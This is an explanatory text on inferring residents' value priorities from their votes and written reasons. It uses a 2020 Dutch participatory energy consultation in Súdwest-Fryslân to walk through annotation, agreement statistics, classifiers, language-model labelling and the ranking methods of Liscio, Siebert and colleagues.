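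In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) use a similar example to argue that value learners should study people's reasons as well as their choices. They draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide what to do. Someone who weighed their values when choosing should therefore mention those values when explaining their choice.

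The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices come from intuition rather than deliberation. If he is right, some written reasons are justifications that people thought of after choosing. Liscio and colleagues reply that they want to support public participation, where deliberation is the aim, rather than model how individuals make moral decisions. That is a fair defence, but the reasons people write may not be their main ones. For example, a resident who writes about the landscape may be mainly concerned about his house price.

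Finding values in text usually takes four steps:

1. Choose a list of values. It can be a general list, such as Schwartz's ten, or one drawn from the texts themselves.
2. Ask people to annotate a sample, which means marking the values they find in each text.
3. Train a model on the annotated sample, or give a language model written instructions (a prompt) and no training.
4. Compare the model's labels with people's labels on texts that the model hasn't seen, and measure the errors.

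### An energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

A Dutch energy consultation is a good example because the researchers documented all four steps. It used participatory value evaluation (PVE), a method in which members of the public take the place of the policymaker. Participants see a set of policy options on a website, divide a limited budget of points or money among them, and can explain each choice in writing. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have also used PVE to study flood protection, heating in Utrecht and infrastructure in Amsterdam. The limited budget forces people to make trade-offs, as in participatory budgeting, but a PVE only produces advice.

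In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a consultation on the future energy policy of Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the north of the Netherlands. Each had 100 points to divide among six options, which the organisers had developed with 45 residents. The team designed the options to get a reaction, not as concrete plans, according to the consultation's official report, *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente* (Spruit and Mouter, 2020).

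Participants could then write a motivation for each option they had given points to, and 876 people wrote 3,229 motivations. The other 500 gave no reasons, so a study of the text leaves out more than a third of the participants.

The motivations show that people supported the same option for different reasons. One participant supported generating energy on a large scale in a few places because it is the most efficient. Another wrote that the municipality should sacrifice a limited area to prevent serious damage to the landscape. The points they gave would not have shown this difference on their own.

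The participants as a whole were not a random sample. The organisers advertised in newspapers and on social media, wrote to 10,000 households and used a market research panel. Spruit and Mouter found that people from the random sample gave slightly fewer points to the option "Residents do it themselves" than people who joined on their own initiative. Volunteers were probably unusually keen on generating their own energy.

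### How the annotators built their list

*Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020) describes how four annotators, Kaptein, Spruit and two student assistants, identified values in the motivations. They started without a list and marked any words that seemed related to a value. This produced 589 different labels, of which 121 occurred at least three times. They grouped these 121 into 17 values using existing theories, including Schwartz's. They then annotated motivations in batches of a hundred and discussed after each batch whether the list still worked. They added one value, and the list of 18 was final after three batches.

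Kaptein interviewed eight people involved in the consultation, and all of them preferred the local list to Schwartz's, mainly because participants would recognise their own values in it. But a general list makes it easier to compare places and topics. When Kaptein compared the energy list with a draft list for a PVE on relaxing the Netherlands' Covid-19 measures, only six values appeared on both.

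Software can speed up the search for values. Kaptein tried a tool that picks out motivations as different as possible from those the annotator has already seen. In one hour he found 15 of the 18 values, while the manual method had taken four to eight hours. But he had already worked on the list of 18, so a newcomer might find fewer.

Annotating the whole consultation takes one person about 65 hours. At the same pace, the Covid-19 consultation, which had more than 30,000 participants, would take about 1,500 hours. The researchers had two weeks from its launch to the final report, so they could read only some of the motivations.

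### How far the annotators agreed

Researchers often measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 motivations and each marks leadership in 20 of them. If each picked their 20 at random, they would agree on about 68 motivations, mostly because both would leave the same ones unmarked. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

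In Súdwest-Fryslân the average kappa between annotators was 0.42, conventionally considered moderate. Kappa was 0.73 for knowledge and 0.58 for leadership, so some values were easier to recognise than others. Kaptein gives several reasons for the disagreement. One annotator might mark a value when 70% sure and another only when 90% sure, and people tend to read their own values into what others write.

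### From 18 values to five

Liscio and colleagues simplified the data by keeping only values with at least 250 labels. They also dropped "necessity", which had 431, because they didn't consider it a well-formulated value. This left five values. The table shows how many motivations for each option received each label.

| | Municipality takes the lead | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale, few places | Energy storage | Supplier to the Netherlands | Total |
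|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 90 | 85 | 102 | 85 | 89 | 58 | 509 |
| Leadership | 349 | 40 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 458 |
| Nature and landscape | 50 | 29 | 11 | 269 | 27 | 47 | 433 |
| Self-determination | 35 | 305 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 391 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 131 | 35 | 17 | 13 | 31 | 307 |
| Average points | 29 | 22 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 93 |

(The average points add up to 93, so some people apparently didn't use all 100.)

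Some of these labels add little information beyond the vote. About three-quarters of the leadership labels belong to "Municipality takes the lead", and a similar share of the self-determination labels belong to "Residents do it themselves". Many participants were probably repeating the option's wording. The cost-effectiveness labels are more informative because they are spread across all six options, so they can't be predicted from the points.

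The five values account for only 47% of all the labels. Fair distribution of benefits and burdens, with 185 labels, is not one of the five, although Spruit and Mouter list it among their six main conclusions. They found that people raised fairness much more often when asked about their concerns than when explaining their points. For example, one resident feared that the area would fill up with wind turbines for the cities in the west. Researchers who only use people's reasons for supporting options may miss values that people are afraid of losing.

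Liscio and colleagues describe their selection as a simplified scenario for demonstrating their methods. A council that wants to know what its residents care about should use the longer list.

### The classifier and its errors

Liscio and colleagues trained RobBERT, a Dutch language model with about 125 million parameters (small by current standards), to label each motivation with any of the five values it expressed. They split the motivations into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

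They scored the model with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose annotators mark leadership in 150 of 1,000 motivations. A model marks it in 120, and 90 of those match the annotators' labels. Precision is 90 / 120 = 0.75, recall is 90 / 150 = 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. A model that never marked leadership would label 850 of the 1,000 motivations correctly, but its F1 would be 0.

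Researchers can calculate F1 across several values in two ways. Micro F1 pools the labels for all the values, so common values count for more. Macro F1 is the average of the scores for each value. RobBERT's micro F1 was 0.64 and its macro F1 was 0.63. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.64 would mean that about a third of the model's labels were wrong and it missed about a third of the correct ones. Two English models scored 0.65 on a machine translation of the motivations, so translation did not noticeably hurt performance.

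Some of these errors may be the annotators' own, since they agreed only moderately with each other. The errors matter less when estimating the values of the whole municipality, because some will cancel out. They matter more for a single resident, because residents who gave reasons wrote fewer than four each on average, and one wrong label could change the estimated order of a person's values.

Researchers can save some annotation work, because the model came close to its maximum score after training on roughly 30% of the available motivations, even when Liscio and colleagues picked them at random.

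### Getting the data

Liscio and colleagues deposited their files with 4TU.ResearchData, a Dutch research archive, under the paper's title, *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. According to the deposit's page, an embargo runs until 1 January 2025 and will end when the paper is published. Anyone who finds the files closed can write to the authors.

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) released on GitHub the data and code for *Taking a SEAT*, a study of 50 of the motivations, which five people had annotated again.

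Data from other consultations are public too, including the responses to the Covid-19 consultation, which Hernández, Mouter and Itten (2021) published in *Participatory Value Evaluation for relaxation of COVID-19 measures*. Some PVE files may contain only the points, which are enough for many studies of choice, so researchers should check for the written reasons before planning text analysis.

### Word lists and early classifiers

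The oldest automatic method is counting words. Researchers list words typical of each value, as in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, and measure how often each list's words appear in a text. Spruit and Mouter give the resident's complaint about wind turbines for western cities as an example of concern about fairness, but this method would miss it because the complaint doesn't contain the word "fair".

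Later methods represented words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. Kaptein tried one such method, Word2Vec, on the Súdwest-Fryslân motivations. Its F1 was about 0.3 across all 18 values and 0.55 across the six most common. Models such as RobBERT, which process the whole sentence, then replaced these methods. Word lists are now mainly useful as a simple baseline that any newer method should beat.

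### Public collections of annotated text

Researchers who can't annotate their own texts can start with a public collection. Four of the best known are these:

| Collection | Size | List of values | Texts | Labels from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touché23-ValueEval | 9,324 arguments | 54 values in 20 groups, adapted from Schwartz | Arguments from editorials, religious texts, political discussions and online democracy platforms | Three crowdworkers per argument |
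| ValueNet | 21,374 scenarios | Schwartz's ten | One-sentence everyday situations | Crowdworkers |
| ValuePrism | About 31,000 situations, 218,000 annotations | Open list of values, rights and duties | Short descriptions of situations or actions | GPT-4, with human checks on a sample |
| ValuesML | 2,648 texts, 74,231 sentences | Schwartz's 19 | News and political manifestos in nine languages | Values scholars |

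The labels in ValueNet and ValuePrism also record whether a value counts for or against an action. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ValuePrism, "Stealing bread to save a starving child", which has a positive label for compassion. In the news and manifesto texts described in *Values ML* (2025), annotators similarly marked whether each value was attained or constrained. Labels like these could be useful for budget data because they can show that a choice harms a value, whereas the Súdwest-Fryslân labels recorded a value only when it supported the participant's choice.

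Size is a poor guide to which collection to use. ValuePrism is by far the largest, but most of its labels record the values GPT-4 associated with a situation. ValuesML has fewer texts, but experts labelled them, and it is the obvious choice for studying party programmes. Touché23-ValueEval is closest to the motivations in a PVE, because each argument includes a reason for or against something.

### Why a classifier may fail on budget proposals

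A model trained on Touché23-ValueEval may not work well on the project descriptions from a participatory budget. Dobrinoiu and colleagues report that earlier attempts to apply value classifiers to a different kind of text from the one they were trained on had limited success, and budget proposals are an especially difficult case.

A model trained on arguments such as "We should build more cycle paths because children deserve a safe way to school" can learn to connect the stated reason with the value of security. A budget proposal such as "Resurfacing of 400 metres of cycle path, Lime Street" gives no reason, so the model has to infer the value from the topic alone, as with project categories.

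Some proposals include reasons, but the proposer chose them, often to win votes. A voter might want a cycle path for a different reason. Proposals also contain words that rarely occur in arguments, such as street names and building materials. A city's values may also be missing from the list the model learned. For example, none of Schwartz's ten categories corresponds exactly to preserving the Frisian landscape.

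To find out how badly a model identifies values in local proposals, researchers have to annotate a few hundred of them and calculate its F1 on that sample. The published F1 only measures performance on arguments.

### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now skip the training step and ask a general-purpose language model to find the values. How well this works depends a lot on the text and the list of values, and some tasks are so subjective that even people barely agree with each other.

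Dobrinoiu and colleagues asked five computer science students to label the 50 energy motivations with a general list of 54 values adapted from Schwartz, and then merged these labels into 20 broader groups. Agreement on values, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.01, barely above chance. Agreement on the topic of each motivation was much higher, at 0.51. Kaptein's annotators had agreed much more about values on the same consultation, probably because they drew their list from the motivations and discussed difficult cases. The students used a general list and were told that their judgements should reflect their own perspectives.

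With so little agreement, there was no single correct set of labels to predict, so Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried to predict each student's labels separately. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 0.22. When they also gave it the student's labels for the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the same motivation and nine similar ones, the average rose to 0.35, and the highest for any student was 0.44. Giving the model only one of these four kinds of label generally didn't help. The method isn't very practical, because each person must first label every new text in four other ways, and it would be easier to ask them about the values.

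Larger models have done better on other texts. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used two GPT-4.1 models, one to detect Schwartz's values in a text and the other to judge whether the text supports or opposes them. The models' agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, was about 0.62 on 240 examples. Agreement between two people was 0.75 for detecting values and 0.81 when they also judged support or opposition.

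*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports an even better result. Two language models jointly chose the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, and two people then labelled each text independently. Individual human labels matched the models' choice 78% of the time (kappa 0.76), while the two people matched each other only 62% of the time (kappa 0.58). When the two people agreed, they almost always agreed with the models as well. But both models agreed on a label for every text, so the collection may contain fewer ambiguous texts than a real consultation.

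Judging how strongly a text expresses a value is harder. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found a correlation of 0.48 across 3,060 pairs of human and model ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which studied the morals people and models drew from stories, Gemini marked values as present far more often than another model did, though both ranked the differences between human and machine-written morals in the same order. Researchers should therefore not compare one city's labels from Gemini with another city's labels from a different model.

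Asking models to compare texts is more reliable than asking them for scores. Kim and colleagues had several models score texts from −10 (strongly against a value) to 10 (strongly for it). The models disagreed about whether the score should be positive or negative 48% of the time. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, and the researchers calculated scores from the rankings, disagreement fell to 29%. Agreement with ValueNet's human labels on whether a text was for or against a value rose from 82.5% to 86.8%.

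Another common remedy is to let several models vote, but this doesn't remove errors the models share. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used five models to label each question in the World Values Survey with the Schwartz values it concerns. For a question about how important friends are in life, all five chose stimulation and conformity, though benevolence seems a more natural choice than either.

The way people check a model's labels also affects the result. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, used GPT-4o-mini to assign Schwartz's values to the annotations in ValuePrism, and psychologists agreed with 95% of a random sample of the labels. Independent annotators in the other studies agreed with each other much less often. One likely reason is that the psychologists were checking existing labels, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to come up with the same one.

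A fairer test compares the model with people who haven't seen its answers, and also measures how well those people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026), six experts each named the most prominent values in 12 interviews. The researchers compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five, which gives a realistic target for a model.

### Grouping judgements by the reasons behind them

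Researchers can also use written reasons without labelling every text from a fixed list. Parappan and Henao start from the problem that people often disagree about a text because they have different values, while most machine learning projects keep only the majority's answer. They sort the individual judgements into value groups and train a model to predict the answers of each group. They tried three ways of forming the groups:

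- *Written reasons.* A program turns each reason into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then puts similar reasons together. A psychologist chose the number of groups that was easiest to interpret. For ValuePrism's judgements about duties there were three: one focused on care and compassion, one on protecting life and obeying the law, and one on dignity, autonomy and truth.
- *An expert taxonomy.* Each judgement goes into one or more of Schwartz's ten values.
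- *Social background.* The groups depend on characteristics of the person judging, such as age, gender and ethnicity.

The first two methods group judgements, so one person can appear in several groups. In the energy consultation, a resident could be in a cost group when writing about storage and in a landscape group when writing about wind turbines. Grouping by social background puts all of a person's judgements in the same groups, and Parappan and Henao treat background only as a proxy for values.

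They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive example than to a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Groups formed from | Data | Majority answers only | Simpler model with groups | Parappan and Henao's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | ValuePrism duties | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
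| Schwartz's values | ValuePrism | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Social background | Safety ratings of chatbot conversations | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

In both ValuePrism tests, most of the improvement came from using value groups, since the simpler model with the same groups did nearly as well. Parappan and Henao's model had a clearer advantage in calibration within each group. When it gave a 70% chance that people in a group would support something, about 70% of them did.

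This method would be attractive for a consultation whose values nobody has listed yet, but it has two drawbacks. The model needs the group of each judgement it predicts, and the first method requires a written reason to assign one, so it couldn't place the 500 people in Súdwest-Fryslân who only gave points. The reason also explains the judgement that the model is predicting, so the group may reveal part of the answer.

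Groups formed from reasons also represent common values better than rare ones. Parappan and Henao trained a model on the three groups for duties and checked its calibration for each of Schwartz's values. The calibration was good for values that appeared often in the data and poor for those that rarely appeared.

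## Estimating one person's value priorities from votes and reasons

Participants in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation divided points among six options and wrote reasons for their choices. Both the points and the reasons are evidence of a participant's values, but they can conflict. A resident might give most of her points to options that other people support because they are cheap, but write only about protecting the landscape.

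In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) proposed five methods for ranking one person's values from their votes and reasons. Each method ranks the five values that the researchers kept from the annotators' longer list. Liscio and colleagues later revised the methods and added a way to choose which participants to question further.

### Using only the points

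The choices-only method starts from a value-option matrix, which links values to options. The researchers built it from annotators' labels for all participants' motivations. A value gets a 1 for an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mention it, and a 0 otherwise. Cooperation, for example, gets a 1 for becoming a major energy supplier, where it had 31 labels, and a 0 for large-scale generation, where it had 17. Every participant starts with the same matrix.

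A value's score is the total points the person gave to the options it counts for. The table below shows a worked example from Liscio and colleagues, in which a resident divides her points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20.

| | Municipality takes the lead | Residents do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale, few places | Energy storage | Supplier to the Netherlands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
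| *Her points* | *10* | *20* | *30* | *20* | *0* | *20* | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination.

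The method ranks cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for everybody, even though the result looks personal. Cost-effectiveness counts for every option, so it gets all 100 points however a person divides them. Raising the threshold somewhat wouldn't help, because even the option with the fewest cost-effectiveness labels has 58.

The matrix also fixes other parts of the ranking in advance. Cooperation counts for every option that leadership counts for, so no division of points can rank leadership above cooperation. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape. All five values count for the first two options, which received about half of all the points, so those points raise every score equally and don't affect the order. A resident who gave all 100 points to "Residents do it themselves" would have five tied values, even though this is arguably the clearest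 possible vote for self-determination.

Much of the problem comes from reducing counts to ones and zeros. Annotators found self-determination about ten times as often as nature in the motivations for "Residents do it themselves", but the matrix treats the two values alike. If the matrix kept the proportions, a vote for that option would count mainly towards self-determination. For future work, Liscio and colleagues instead suggest a table for each option that compares every pair of values.

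### Using only the reasons

The motivations-only method counts how many of a person's motivations mention each value. Suppose the same resident gave these reasons:

- *Municipality takes the lead:* somebody has to take charge (leadership).
- *Residents do it themselves:* people should decide about their own homes (self-determination).
- *Large-scale, few places:* it spares the rest of the countryside (nature and landscape).
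- *Supplier to the Netherlands:* clean energy is good for nature everywhere (nature and landscape).

She gave no reason for her 30 points to the market. Nature and landscape gets 2, leadership and self-determination get 1 each, and cost-effectiveness and cooperation get 0.

This method doesn't need the matrix, so it avoids the results built into it. But it ignores the points, so a reason for a 10-point option counts as much as a reason for a 30-point one. Ties are also common, because most people gave only a few reasons.

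### Combining points and reasons

The other three methods use both kinds of evidence, and they let the reasons settle any conflict.

*Motivations as tie-breakers.* This method keeps the choices-only ranking except where two values have the same score, and uses motivations to order those. If someone divides her points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If her motivations mention cooperation but not leadership, cooperation moves ahead. If they mention both or neither, the tie remains. This tie is common because the two values differ only on the supplier option, so they tie for everyone who gave that option no points.

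*Motivations overriding choices* looks for a value that ranks high on points but appears in none of the person's reasons. When the person gives a lower-ranked value as the reason for an option, the method treats the matrix as wrong about her and changes the higher-ranked value's 1 to 0 for that option. Our resident never mentioned cost-effectiveness or cooperation, her top two values on points, so they lose the points from all four options she gave reasons for and keep only the 30 from the market. Nature and landscape now comes first with 70.

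*Conflicts between motivations.* This method compares the reasons a person gave for different options. In the matrix, leadership and self-determination both count toward each of the first two options. Our resident mentioned only leadership for one and only self-determination for the other, so her two reasons imply opposite rankings of these values. The method removes each value from the option where she didn't mention it. Leadership loses 20 points and self-determination loses 10, but the order of her values doesn't change.

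Liscio and colleagues also ran the three methods in sequence, first resolving conflicts between motivations, then letting motivations override choices, then breaking ties. They chose this order because it consistently did better than the order with the first two steps swapped. The table shows our resident's scores.

| | Choices only | Motivations only | Motivations override choices | Conflicts between motivations | Combined |
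|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 2 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 1 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 0 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The combined ranking is much closer to what she wrote, but it still puts self-determination below two values she never mentioned. Those two keep their points from the market option, for which she gave no reason, so the method uses what other people wrote instead.

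The methods also only remove links, so a person's unusual reason doesn't count toward their estimated priorities. Suppose someone gives points to energy storage for the sake of cooperation. Cooperation has a 0 for storage because only 13 people gave that reason. The override method takes storage away from cost-effectiveness but doesn't add it to cooperation, so those points count toward neither value. On average, the combined method cut the number of ones in a person's matrix from 21 to about 16. Liscio and colleagues warn that a matrix could become too empty if it started with fewer ones or if a city reused it over several consultations.

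The override method's description differs from its printed algorithm. According to the description, a value loses its link only if the person never mentioned it. The algorithm removes any value that ranks above the one mentioned, even if the person gave both as reasons for the same option. For our resident, the algorithm would produce a tie between nature and leadership. Anyone reimplementing the method can check the code that Liscio and colleagues have published.

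### Why the reasons take priority

The case for trusting reasons over points rests on Scheffler's link between valuing something and treating it as a reason. Scheffler argues in *Equality and Tradition* that valuing something is a separate attitude from wanting it or believing it to be valuable, as Garthoff explains in a review of the book.

Siebert and colleagues illustrate the idea with Alice, who values online privacy. When her friends discuss careless use of social media, we would expect her to bring up privacy. She may still post a photo of herself speaking at a conference, because she cares more about recognition in that case. But if privacy never counts as a reason for her, she probably doesn't value it.

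The example supports a weaker conclusion than the methods need. Alice's silence is informative because it lasts across many discussions. The override method, however, treats a value as irrelevant to an option if a resident doesn't mention it in a few short texts entered in an online form. The resident may have left out cost because she thought it too obvious to mention.

A more serious objection, from Haidt, is that people may make up their reasons after choosing. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) surveyed 160 people in a Swedish park on moral questions, then secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated, using a glued paper slip. When asked to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg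 and colleagues, 2013) used a similar method on political opinions during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain.

If someone can argue for a fuel tax she opposed ten minutes earlier, her arguments are poor evidence of what led to her answer. But later studies weaken this argument. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) found that Argentine participants were less confident in altered answers even when they didn't notice the change, and that their voting intentions stayed the same, whereas the Swedish voters' intentions had shifted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) found that participants' pupils widened when researchers showed them a picture they hadn't chosen, whether or not they mentioned the swap. This suggests people often notice and keep quiet.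 The pictures were photographs and faces, though, so the result may not carry over to political opinions.

There is also direct evidence that people can report their priorities. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes for each option, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Participants could see the attributes and knew from the start to watch how they chose, so their task was easier than explaining a vote on energy policy.

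Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, studied written reasons like those in the consultation. Their 86 participants chose between pairs of lotteries and explained each choice in their own words, and a language model matched the explanations to a list of 47 possible reasons. The reasons it identified pointed to the option the person had chosen in 95% of cases. This doesn't answer the objection that people may invent reasons afterwards, because invented reasons would also fit the choice. A better test is whether reasons help to predict other choices. Predictions based on written reasons were as good as those based on past choices alone, or up to 3.5 percentage points better.

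The same study found that people's reasons depended much more on the lotteries in front of them than on who was choosing, which makes individual priorities harder to estimate. A person's own past reasons predicted 65.1% of their new choices, the same as the average for all participants. Knowing which reasons people usually gave for that pair of lotteries raised the figure to 76.3%. People may differ more over energy policy than over lotteries, which involve money and risk. But many participants in the consultation probably repeated an option's wording, so their reasons may also reflect the option as much as their own priorities.

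### Comparing the methods with two judges

To test the methods, Liscio and colleagues asked two people who knew about values and this consultation to read participants' points and motivations. The judges didn't know how the methods worked. For each participant, they compared up to four pairs of values and said which one ranked higher, or answered that the two were equal or that they didn't know.

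The judges made 1,047 comparisons, and 766 remained after the researchers removed the "I don't know" answers. The two judges had 269 comparisons in common and agreed on 122 of them (45%), with a kappa of 0.247.

That kappa implies that the judges would have agreed on about 27% of the comparisons by chance, and that their actual agreement was only a quarter of the way from there to 100%. This is conventionally called "fair" agreement, but two informed people reading the same points and the same text usually disagreed about what a resident cared about most.

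The researchers then judged the methods against the 122 agreed answers. The combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as the choices-only method. The motivations-only method and the override method also did much better than choices alone, and the method for conflicts between motivations did slightly worse. The combined method was only slightly ahead of motivations alone, and Liscio and colleagues say this difference would need to be confirmed with other data.

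The ratio of 2.64 implies that the choices-only method matched at most 38% of the agreed answers, since a higher share would put the other method above 100%. Each question had three possible answers, so this is close to guessing, as one would expect from a method that puts cost-effectiveness first for everybody. The researchers also picked pairs of values from rankings on which the methods disagreed, so the ratio exaggerates how much the methods differ over a person's whole ranking. The comparison also leaves out 147 harder cases, on which the judges disagreed.

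Siebert and colleagues had reported an earlier, higher figure of 3.31 from the same number of comparisons. Their matrix had a 1 for cooperation under large-scale generation, although that cell had only 17 labels, which was below the threshold. The later paper corrected the cell, which may explain part of the drop.

The method used can change what a council would conclude about its residents. On average, leadership tied for last when the researchers used only points and ranked first when they used only motivations. The combined method put cost-effectiveness and nature at the top, with no significant differences among the other three.

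It is also unclear whether the judges are a good standard. They formed their opinions partly by reading the motivations, which favours methods that use motivations. Morris and colleagues showed outside observers all of another person's choices and paid them for accuracy. The observers still estimated that person's weights clearly less well than the person did, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

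The participants themselves would be better judges, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledge. *AI and My Values* (2026) reports a test in which people judged charts of their own values. A language model inferred the charts from people's chats, and they correlated moderately (about 0.58) with the same people's answers to a Schwartz questionnaire. When people compared the model's chart with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which, 75% preferred the one from their answers. The model did worse on values that had never come up in conversation, and any method that relies on what people happen to write has the same weakness.

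### Asking the people whose answers conflict

Liscio and colleagues want to use their methods during a consultation, with a program that asks participants whether it has interpreted their reasons correctly. Questioning everybody would put people off, so they proposed starting with the people whose points and reasons conflict most. They think these conflicts reveal the program's biggest mistakes. Correcting those mistakes should improve the text classifier, and so the estimates for everybody else.

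They measured conflict with the Kemeny distance between a person's choices-only and motivations-only rankings. Each pair of values ranked in opposite orders adds 2, and each pair tied in only one ranking adds 1. With five values, the maximum is 20. Our resident's two rankings put six pairs in opposite orders, and two more pairs tie only in the motivations-only ranking, so her distance is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14. The average in the consultation was 8, so the program would probably question her early on.

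The researchers tested the idea by simulation. They trained the classifier on the labelled motivations of 10% of the available participants and hid the other labels. In each round they picked the 39 participants with the largest distances, revealed the annotators' labels for their motivations as if the participants had supplied them, and retrained the classifier. They compared this with picking 39 participants at random and with picking the 145 motivations with the least certain predictions.

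All three strategies improved the classifier and the value rankings at about the same rate. With about 15% of the motivations labelled, picking uncertain motivations gave slightly worse rankings than the other two strategies, but the gap was too small to support a conclusion. Asking the most inconsistent people worked no better than asking random people.

Liscio and colleagues give two possible explanations. One is that the rankings' accuracy depends mostly on how many motivations the classifier labels correctly, and in such a small dataset every way of adding labels helped equally. The other is that the distance may be a poor guide to whom to ask, because large distances were normal in this consultation.

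The second explanation is well supported. The strategy kept choosing people who had written less than average, because a person who mentions few values has a motivations-only ranking full of ties. Someone whose only motivation mentions one value has a distance of at least 6 from any choices-only ranking without ties, even if she is perfectly consistent. The choices-only ranking also always has cost-effectiveness at the top, so anyone who didn't write about money looks inconsistent. The strategy was therefore partly selecting people who wrote little or who disagreed with the matrix, and the classifier could learn less from their answers.

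A better measure might fix this. Liscio and colleagues suggest targeting people with the most unusual division of points or the most ties in their estimated ranking. The program could also ask about the ranking directly, as in the sketch by Siebert and colleagues, where it asks a user whether privacy really is more important to her than social recognition. Her answer would correct the ranking itself, whereas confirming a label corrects only one input to it.

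Such questions may affect the answers, however. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to a language model about a dilemma temporarily shifted people's reported priorities away from social aims and towards personal ones, such as achievement and independence. This happened even though the model's instructions named no values and told it not to argue for any. A consultation that uses a language model to question residents should therefore keep their original points and reasons, so that analysts can see which priorities changed.

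## Estimating the value priorities of groups

Most people who took part in the Dutch energy consultation wrote too few reasons for anyone to rank their values with confidence. Pooling their responses helps because people with similar priorities provide evidence about one another.

In the train example, the consultant chooses the fast train A with probability 0.73 and the student with probability 0.20. Suppose ten travellers all have the consultant's weights or all have the student's, and each chooses once. If seven of them take train A, the odds are about 350 to 1 that they have the consultant's weights. A single traveller's choice of train A would give odds of less than 4 to 1.

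This only works if the ten travellers have similar priorities. For a crowd of half consultants and half students, if we keep comfort at 0.1, the best-fitting weights are about 0.41 for time and 0.49 for cost, which don't match the priorities of anyone in the crowd.

A compromise is to look for a few groups with different priorities and estimate one value system for each.

### One grounding, several value systems

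The method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published in 2025 describes a society by a grounding that everybody shares, a small number of value systems written as weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems. The people who share a value system form a cluster. There can be as few as one cluster or as many as there are people.

Three measures show how good such a description is:

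- *Coherence* is about the grounding. For each person, we calculate the share of their judgements about a single value that the grounding reproduces, then average over people and values.
- *Representativeness* is about the weights. For each person, we calculate the share of their overall choices that their cluster's value system reproduces, then average over people.
- *Conciseness* is about how different the clusters are. For every two value systems, we calculate the share of comparisons on which they favour different options. Conciseness is the smallest of these shares.

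If three people each make nine choices and a description reproduces 9, 7 and 5 of them respectively, its representativeness is 78%. If two value systems in the description favour different options only 10% of the time, its conciseness is at most 0.10, and one of the two is probably unnecessary.

Representativeness measures only how often people choose the option the model ranks first, so it can't reach 100% when people choose inconsistently. The consultant takes train B 27% of the time, so even a model with her exact weights would match only 73% of her choices between these two trains.

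Disagreement also limits coherence. If 30% of people think route X is less comfortable than route Y and the rest think the opposite, no shared grounding can reproduce more than 70% of their judgements about that pair. Low coherence is therefore a sign that people disagree about what a value means.

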